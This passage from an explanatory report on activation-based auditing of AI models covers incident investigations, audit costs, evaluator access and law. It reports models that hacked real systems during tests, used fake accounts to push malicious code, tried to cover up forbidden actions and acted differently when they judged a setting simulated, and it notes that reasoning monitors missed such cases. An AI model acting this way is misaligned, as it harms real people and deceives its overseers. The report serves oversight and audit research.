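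A clear answer is hard to get because a model that has just written "this is a simulation" will have activations related to simulations, whatever else it represents. A better test would extract activations from tokens where the model has received new evidence but not yet commented on it, and compare them with its activations on matched real and simulated systems. Suppressing the relevant direction could then show whether that direction affected the decision to attack. But the rerun experiments suggest that in many cases the model might have attacked whether it believed the system was real or simulated, so knowing its belief would not fully explain what it did.

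As part of the inquiry, Anthropic also tested several of its monitors on the main incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to judge that nobody was being harmed. This is a good reason to try activation monitors on such cases, though they would need to be tested on the same transcripts before anyone could say they do better.

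Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. Reading activations would not have made up for this gap, because an auditor can only read a model's activations in situations that somebody has thought to test.

Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that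 almost no other developer could run such a search, and that duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them.

### METR's six-day review at OpenAI

METR's review of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face was a very different kind of inquiry. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of the review.

| | Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents | METR's review of the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach |
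|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The developer's own staff | Three outside researchers |
| Time | About six weeks between the first report and the full assessment | Six days |
| Questions | Chosen by Anthropic | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Use of the models | Reran them on altered transcripts and examined their activations | Could not query the main model |
| Control over the report | Anthropic | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

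METR's researchers were independent of OpenAI, but they could not run the experiments that were most informative in Anthropic's inquiry. An investigator who can't run a model can't change the evidence in a transcript to see whether the model acts differently, or replay the transcript to recover the model's activations. They have only records of what the model wrote and did, and explanations from the developer's staff. Anthropic's mistake in July shows the risk of inferring a model's beliefs from such records.

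With access to the main model, METR could have rerun it from the point where it left the test environment, to learn how often it would leave again and what evidence would stop it. Activations might have helped show whether the model recognised that it was outside the test. Judging by Anthropic's results, the reruns would have been the higher priority in a six-day visit.

Anthropic has also agreed to an outside investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR will look at all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic had not studied in depth by September. If METR can repeat Anthropic's analysis of the activations, it would provide the independent check that the published findings lack.

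### The disagreement over newer models

AISI observed similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

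AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behave better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, or from newer models recognising that they are being evaluated. In Anthropic's September assessment, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated before doing anything harmful.

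Suppressing evaluation awareness to settle this could produce a result that is hard to interpret. The belief that someone is testing its conduct could make a model behave better, while the belief that the systems it is using are fake could make it behave worse. A vector that removes both beliefs could leave the amount of misconduct unchanged even if each belief had a large effect. Investigators would need a separate vector for each belief, and evidence that each vector affects only that belief.

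### Selection and missing denominators

Anthropic chose the models, methods and examples in nearly all of these cases, and it graded much of the evidence with its own models. It presents the flagged training transcripts from Mythos Preview as a few examples of many. Readers can't tell how typical these examples are, or how often the same features were active in transcripts where nothing was wrong.

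Hindsight is a related problem, because in many of the cases the researchers already knew that the model had misbehaved when they looked at its activations. They had a large dictionary of features and thousands of tokens to search, so they had a good chance of finding a feature with a suspicious label. Researchers could guard against this by hiding the outcome from whoever interprets the activations and mixing in similar transcripts without misconduct. The comparison between destructive actions and harmless pauses comes closest to this, since it used otherwise similar transcripts and averaged over many of them.

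Anthropic does report some failures, including the missing grader feature, the unsuccessful attempt to trace changes during training, and the search that found no root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. But these appear alongside successes, and there is no count of audits in which the tools found nothing or suggested something false. Without that count, nobody can estimate how often an activation audit of a frontier model produces a useful result.

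Many of the findings for Mythos Preview also come from earlier versions of the model, so they may not apply to the one that partners received. Some details will never be public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder incidents, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but names none of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the text, but they would need the model's weights to check what it found in the activations.

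### Why Anthropic moved its interpretability team towards this work

Lindsey, explaining the team's new priorities in December 2026, cites incident investigations as one reason for the change. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers increasingly need to establish what caused an incident and explain it to the public. This often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and they are more urgent because written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape future models' behaviour, and will continue some basic research on how models think and generalize.

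## Cost, access and feasibility for different organisations

Nearly all the published case reports come from one developer, but a much smaller organisation could afford most activation methods. Skilled labour costs far more than computing, and many organisations can't read their model's activations however much they spend.

### What an audit costs

Prices vary with the supplier and the contract, so the estimates here assume round figures of $3 an hour for a high-end GPU and $25 a month per terabyte of storage.

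Storage depends mostly on how much the auditor decides to keep. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with its 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, one layer takes

$$10^7 \times 8{,}192 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 164\ \text{GB}$$

and all 80 layers take about 13 TB, which would cost roughly $330 a month. Keeping one averaged vector per transcript reduces this to 164 MB per layer. But an auditor who keeps only averages can't later try a different kind of pooling, or ask an activation explainer about one suspicious token.

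Auditors are often better off saving the token IDs, which take about 40 MB, rather than the activations, and recomputing activations when needed. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for 10 million tokens. GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about one GPU-hour. Even at a quarter of that efficiency, the run would cost about $12, far less than storing every layer for a month. Writing all 13 TB of activations to disk at one gigabyte per second would take 3.6 hours, which may be longer than computing them.

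Very large models are also affordable to test. With the add-on vLLM-Lens, running three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing transcripts took about two minutes on four GPUs for the 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss. The same test took about four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. At $3 per GPU per hour, these runs would cost about 40 cents and $3.50.

People's time costs much more. This is a possible budget for the imaginary bank's audit of its customer assistant:

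| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 1,000 transcripts, two readers, five minutes each, $60 an hour | $10,000 |
| Engineering | 80 hours at $100 | $8,000 |
| Expert judgement | 40 hours at $150 | $6,000 |
| Computing | 100 GPU-hours, including control tests and a planted-fault model | $300 |
| Storage | One layer for three months | $12 |

Computing and storage make up just over 1% of the total. They would cost more if the bank reserved a server, since four GPUs for two weeks come to about $4,000 however little the auditor uses them.

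Access to activations can pay for itself by reducing the number of transcripts that need labels. In the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues, 100 labelled transcripts with access to one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. At $10 per transcript, labelling the extra 2,900 would cost $29,000. That saving applies only to the kind of lie in the training data. Language models can also draft labels cheaply, but a person still has to check a sample.

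Expert judgement is the hardest item to budget for. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, which would cost $36,000 at $150 an hour. Their final verdicts were still wrong on three of the five. A small budget may pay for enough expert time to answer one narrow question, but not to find out whether anything is wrong with a model.

### Methods ranked by cost

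These are rough estimates for the same 70-billion-parameter model. They assume the GPUs run at the higher of the two efficiencies above. Real projects often need several attempts.

| Method | Main computing task | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or steering vector | Read 10 million tokens | About $3 |
| Ready-made sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Read the same tokens and apply the encoder | About $3 |
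| New SAE | Read a billion tokens and train a dictionary of 100,000 features | About $300 |
| Activation Oracle | Fine-tune a copy of the model on 200 million tokens | About $200 |
| Natural language autoencoder | Train two copies while one writes 800 million tokens | At least $1,400 |

Fitting a probe takes an ordinary computer a few minutes at most, so nearly all of the $3 is for running the model. Running a trained probe on live traffic costs very little.

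If someone has published an SAE for the right model and layer, trying it costs almost nothing. An auditor should first check how well it reconstructs activations from the deployed version, because fine-tuning may have added something that the SAE doesn't capture.

The largest part of the $300 computing cost for a new SAE is running the language model to produce activations. Training the dictionary accounts for less than a tenth. Labelling the features could easily cost more than both combined, since even one cent per feature comes to $1,000.

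An Activation Oracle costs about as much to train as an SAE, and an auditor can reuse it on fine-tuned copies of the model. Natural language autoencoders cost more because the verbaliser generates so much text during training. The 800 million tokens come from generating eight 100-token descriptions for each of a million activations. GPUs generate text much less efficiently than they process it, so the true cost is probably several times the figure in the table.

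A bank could easily afford any of these sums, but staff who can train an explainer and recognise when details in its output are false are scarce and expensive. A probe is usually the better choice for a known property, so few organisations outside the large developers have a reason to train their own SAE or explainer.

### Shared tools and rule sets

Small organisations would benefit most from not having to build their own detectors. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic), a project that aims to make activation rules shareable. It replaces broad labels such as "cybercrime" with small "cognitive elements", such as "create content" or "personal information". A rule combines several elements into a logical statement, which might describe phishing, for example, and triggers an alert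 when the statement is true. The project follows the example of Snort and YARA, two widely used formats in which security teams share rules for recognising network attacks and malware.

Requiring several elements reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. If two detectors make independent errors, and each catches 90% of the text containing its element and wrongly flags 5% of other text, a rule that requires both will catch 81% of real cases and wrongly flag 0.25% of text that contains neither element. Harmless text that contains one of the elements is much more likely to trigger the rule.

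The rules may be easier to share than the detectors. A rule such as "creates content and uses personal information" makes sense for any model, but somebody would have to train or at least recalibrate the detectors for each model and retest them after an update.

GAVEL was still a research project in July 2026, when its developers were about to present it at the Black Hat security conference. SC Media reports that the approach should work across languages and catch malicious requests that attackers have reworded to get past content filters. But Google's preferred probe missed many harmful requests disguised as stories, so a company should keep its existing filters while it tries GAVEL's rules.

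Other shared tools are more developed. vLLM-Lens and Petri are free to use, and AuditBench's public models let an auditor practise on models with known faults before examining one whose faults are unknown.

### What a developer can do

A developer can use every method in this comparison on its own models. It can also search the training data, compare versions from different points in training and retrain a model to test an explanation.

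For a frontier developer, the cost of an activation audit is tiny compared with that of training the model. A reasonable minimum before each major release would be to:

- run thorough red-teaming, including automated prompts that adapt to the model's replies;
- measure evaluation awareness in the red-team transcripts, and repeat the most important tests with that awareness suppressed;
- compare the new model's activations with the previous version's on a fixed set of transcripts;
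- run the same audit on one clean model and at least one planted-fault model, to learn how often the audit is wrong.

The last item is the easiest to cut when a release is late, though a clean result means little without it.

A developer can hire outside specialists in interpretability, but it can't produce an independent judgement by itself. Employees whose company wants to release a model may interpret ambiguous evidence generously.

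### What a company running open weights can do

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can train probes, steer the model or replay old complaints without anyone's permission. Vadlamani and colleagues think open models have spread partly because users can evaluate them for themselves. If the company fine-tuned the model itself, it also has the fine-tuning data and can compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

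A company that deploys another developer's model usually has to ask that developer about the model's earlier development, including the contents of the training data, what was filtered out and any known faults. If a contractor did the fine-tuning, the company should ask for the adapter, the training examples and the exact version of the original model. It costs nothing to put these requests in a contract, and they may be impossible to satisfy two years later.

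The cheapest useful audit starts from a complaint or a red-team result. The company labels 100 to 200 transcripts, trains one probe on the model's activations and compares it with a text-only classifier. At $10 a transcript, labelling costs at most $2,000, and an engineer who knows the tools could finish the work in about a week. If the classifier does equally well, the company can use it instead. The full $24,000 audit would be justified only if the probe did clearly better.

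The bank doesn't need even the first step if it only wants to know how often its assistant gives the wrong fee. It should compare a random sample of answers with its price list. The reason for a wrong answer matters when it would change what the bank does next. For example, the assistant needs better documents if it lacks the information, but may need a different system prompt or different training if it misstates a fee it could report correctly.

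### What an API customer can do

An API customer can't read the model's activations, but it could feed the transcripts to an open-weight model and train a probe on that model's activations. The probe might monitor text well, but it would show nothing about what the supplier's model had computed.

Running prompt tests at this scale is cheap, and costs far less than reading the results carefully. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the 25,000 tokens an AuditBench agent writes in each audit cost about 13 cents. Including the target's replies and the text the agent rereads, a hundred audits might cost around $100. A test for discrimination with 5,000 applications from each of two groups, at 500 tokens each, would cost about $25.

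The customer's minimum audit is therefore a set of prompts drawn from its own use of the model, with matched cases where discrimination is possible and a person to check the judge's decisions. It should repeat the set whenever the model changes. For the rest it depends on the supplier, which it can ask for:

- notice before a model update, and a way to keep using the old version during testing;
- token probabilities, if the API doesn't already provide them;
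- the supplier's audit report, with its control tests and false positive rates;
- scores from the supplier's own probes on a set of transcripts that the customer has labelled.

The last request is unusual, but it is practical because the supplier would return only scores and keep the activations and probes private. A small customer will probably have little success with this request, but a government or a large bank has more bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially in health and defence.

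A customer that needs to read activations can switch to an open-weight model. Running four GPUs all month would cost about $8,800, excluding staff, so few companies would switch for an audit alone. Switching makes more sense for a company that has other reasons to run its own model, such as keeping customer data on its premises.

### Proposals for outside auditors' access

Outside auditors usually have less access to a model than the developer's own staff. Vadlamani and colleagues list white-box access as typical for internal teams, grey-box access for trusted third parties and black-box access for independent researchers and users. Regulators fall between grey-box and white-box.

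Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more non-public information and an examination of the whole company. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible; at the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Internal access to a model is only part of the proposal, which also includes staff interviews, governance records and information on how the company uses its computing power.

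Charnock and colleagues separate three kinds of access that people often confuse: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
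| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The grey-box category (AL2) includes a limited view of activations, so an auditor could train a probe. Steering generally requires AL3 because the auditor has to change the model's internal states.

The length of an evaluator's access to a model can matter as much as its depth. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. An activation audit needs time for labelling and control tests, so a week of white-box access may produce little beyond what a week of prompting would. Longer audits have a drawback too, because the developer may change the model before release.

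Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the strongest demand, calling for developers to give evaluators activations by default wherever sandbagging or evaluation awareness might reasonably be suspected. It also proposes that outside evaluators should be able to use steering to suppress evaluation awareness if the developer did so in its own tests.

In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 that Apollo cites, researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that prompts alone can give a misleading result, but the researchers edited the model's written reasoning, not its activations, and a developer could offer that kind of editing without exposing any internals. Anthropic's steering of Claude Mythos Preview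 more directly supports the case for access to activations.

The parity proposal is easier to defend than access by default. An outside evaluator needs to be able to steer the model to check a result that depends on steering, and the developer has already built the tools to do this. Apollo evaluates models professionally and would benefit from both proposals, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

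### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers with good access got unreleased models and their written reasoning. OpenAI has given some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the chain of thought. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

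In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this arrangement can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

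Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluation partner on September 18. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work will include red-teaming and alignment assessments, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

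Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team began to receive employee-like access in October and will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic employees on the right team can read activations, so METR might be able to repeat some of the company's internal analyses. Whether it does will depend on its priorities and its expertise in interpretability.

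OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion.

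Goodfire's assignment is the closest to an activation audit. Its interpretability researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what they learn. But their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak basis for public assurance.

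Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce staff will have access to raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. The list of what they can access doesn't mention activations. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. OpenAI provides the computing and devices but doesn't pay Transluce.

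Transluce says that this is not employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same criticism from safety researchers. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

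### Secrets, privacy and secure access

Developers have real reasons to restrict access to internals. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal the size of a model's vectors, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the weights. Evaluators also work for competing companies and may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. If an evaluator has a version of the model without safeguards, a leak or a dishonest employee could lead to its misuse.

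Part of this risk exists even without white-box access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use an ordinary API to extract training data or train a competing model on the outputs. An auditor's access adds to that risk, but the auditor is known and under contract, and the developer can record everything they do.

Saved activations also pose a privacy risk. Explainers can recover much of the text behind an activation, so deleting a transcript while keeping its activations doesn't make a user anonymous. An organisation should protect saved activations as carefully as the conversations they came from and delete them on the same schedule.

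Auditors can get secure access through an API designed for audits, which lets them send requests to read or steer particular layers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also work on the developer's premises and devices, as Transluce's staff will. Charnock and colleagues propose further precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and access limited to what each person needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it.

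An API could also return a probe's scores without the activations, but an auditor with enough scores could reconstruct the activations. Each score w·h gives the auditor one equation about the activation h, so scores from 8,192 linearly independent probes would be enough to calculate a vector of 8,192 numbers exactly. The developer could prevent this by limiting the number of probes per transcript, rounding the scores or releasing only totals over many transcripts. An honest auditor needs far fewer than 8,192 probes, so a limit of a few dozen would rarely interfere with an audit.

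Cryptographic methods might eventually let an auditor run tests without seeing the model. Charnock and colleagues think these methods need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them. Auditors can already work on-site, but this takes up the developer's staff time, which a small company may not have. A single contact person can reduce the burden.

The harder conflict is over publication. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both evaluators can say publicly that restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce's complete findings also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights are valuable,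 but readers who know that OpenAI withheld some evidence still can't judge what it would have shown.

Redactions are a particular problem for activation audits because nobody can judge a finding without knowing the layer, the number of features searched and the control scores. Reporting these details reveals a little about the model's architecture, so developers and auditors should agree before the work begins that the control scores will be public.

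### Legal duties to give access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a standard for access to activations. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Apollo, adequate access for in-house evaluators under the code includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and the raw scores behind token probabilities.

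The code calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that includes. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three levels of access, which puts white-box access under "more innovative". Apollo wants official guidelines to treat access to activations as part of the state of the art. A company could more easily decline to provide something that counts only as innovative. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, before the evidence of unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview, and expected the standards to change.

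Regulators have legal powers of access that ordinary auditors and customers lack. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and doesn't require developers to open a model's internals to outside auditors. Goyal and colleagues explain that the duty to report covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines around death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger it.

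Bills in the US Congress would require audits of frontier companies, but if the requirement is general, a developer could satisfy it by providing documents and an API. A law meant to secure access to activations would have to require that access explicitly, set the time allowed, and give auditors the right to steer the model and publish control scores. Until such a law passes, most outside auditors will get only the access they can negotiate.
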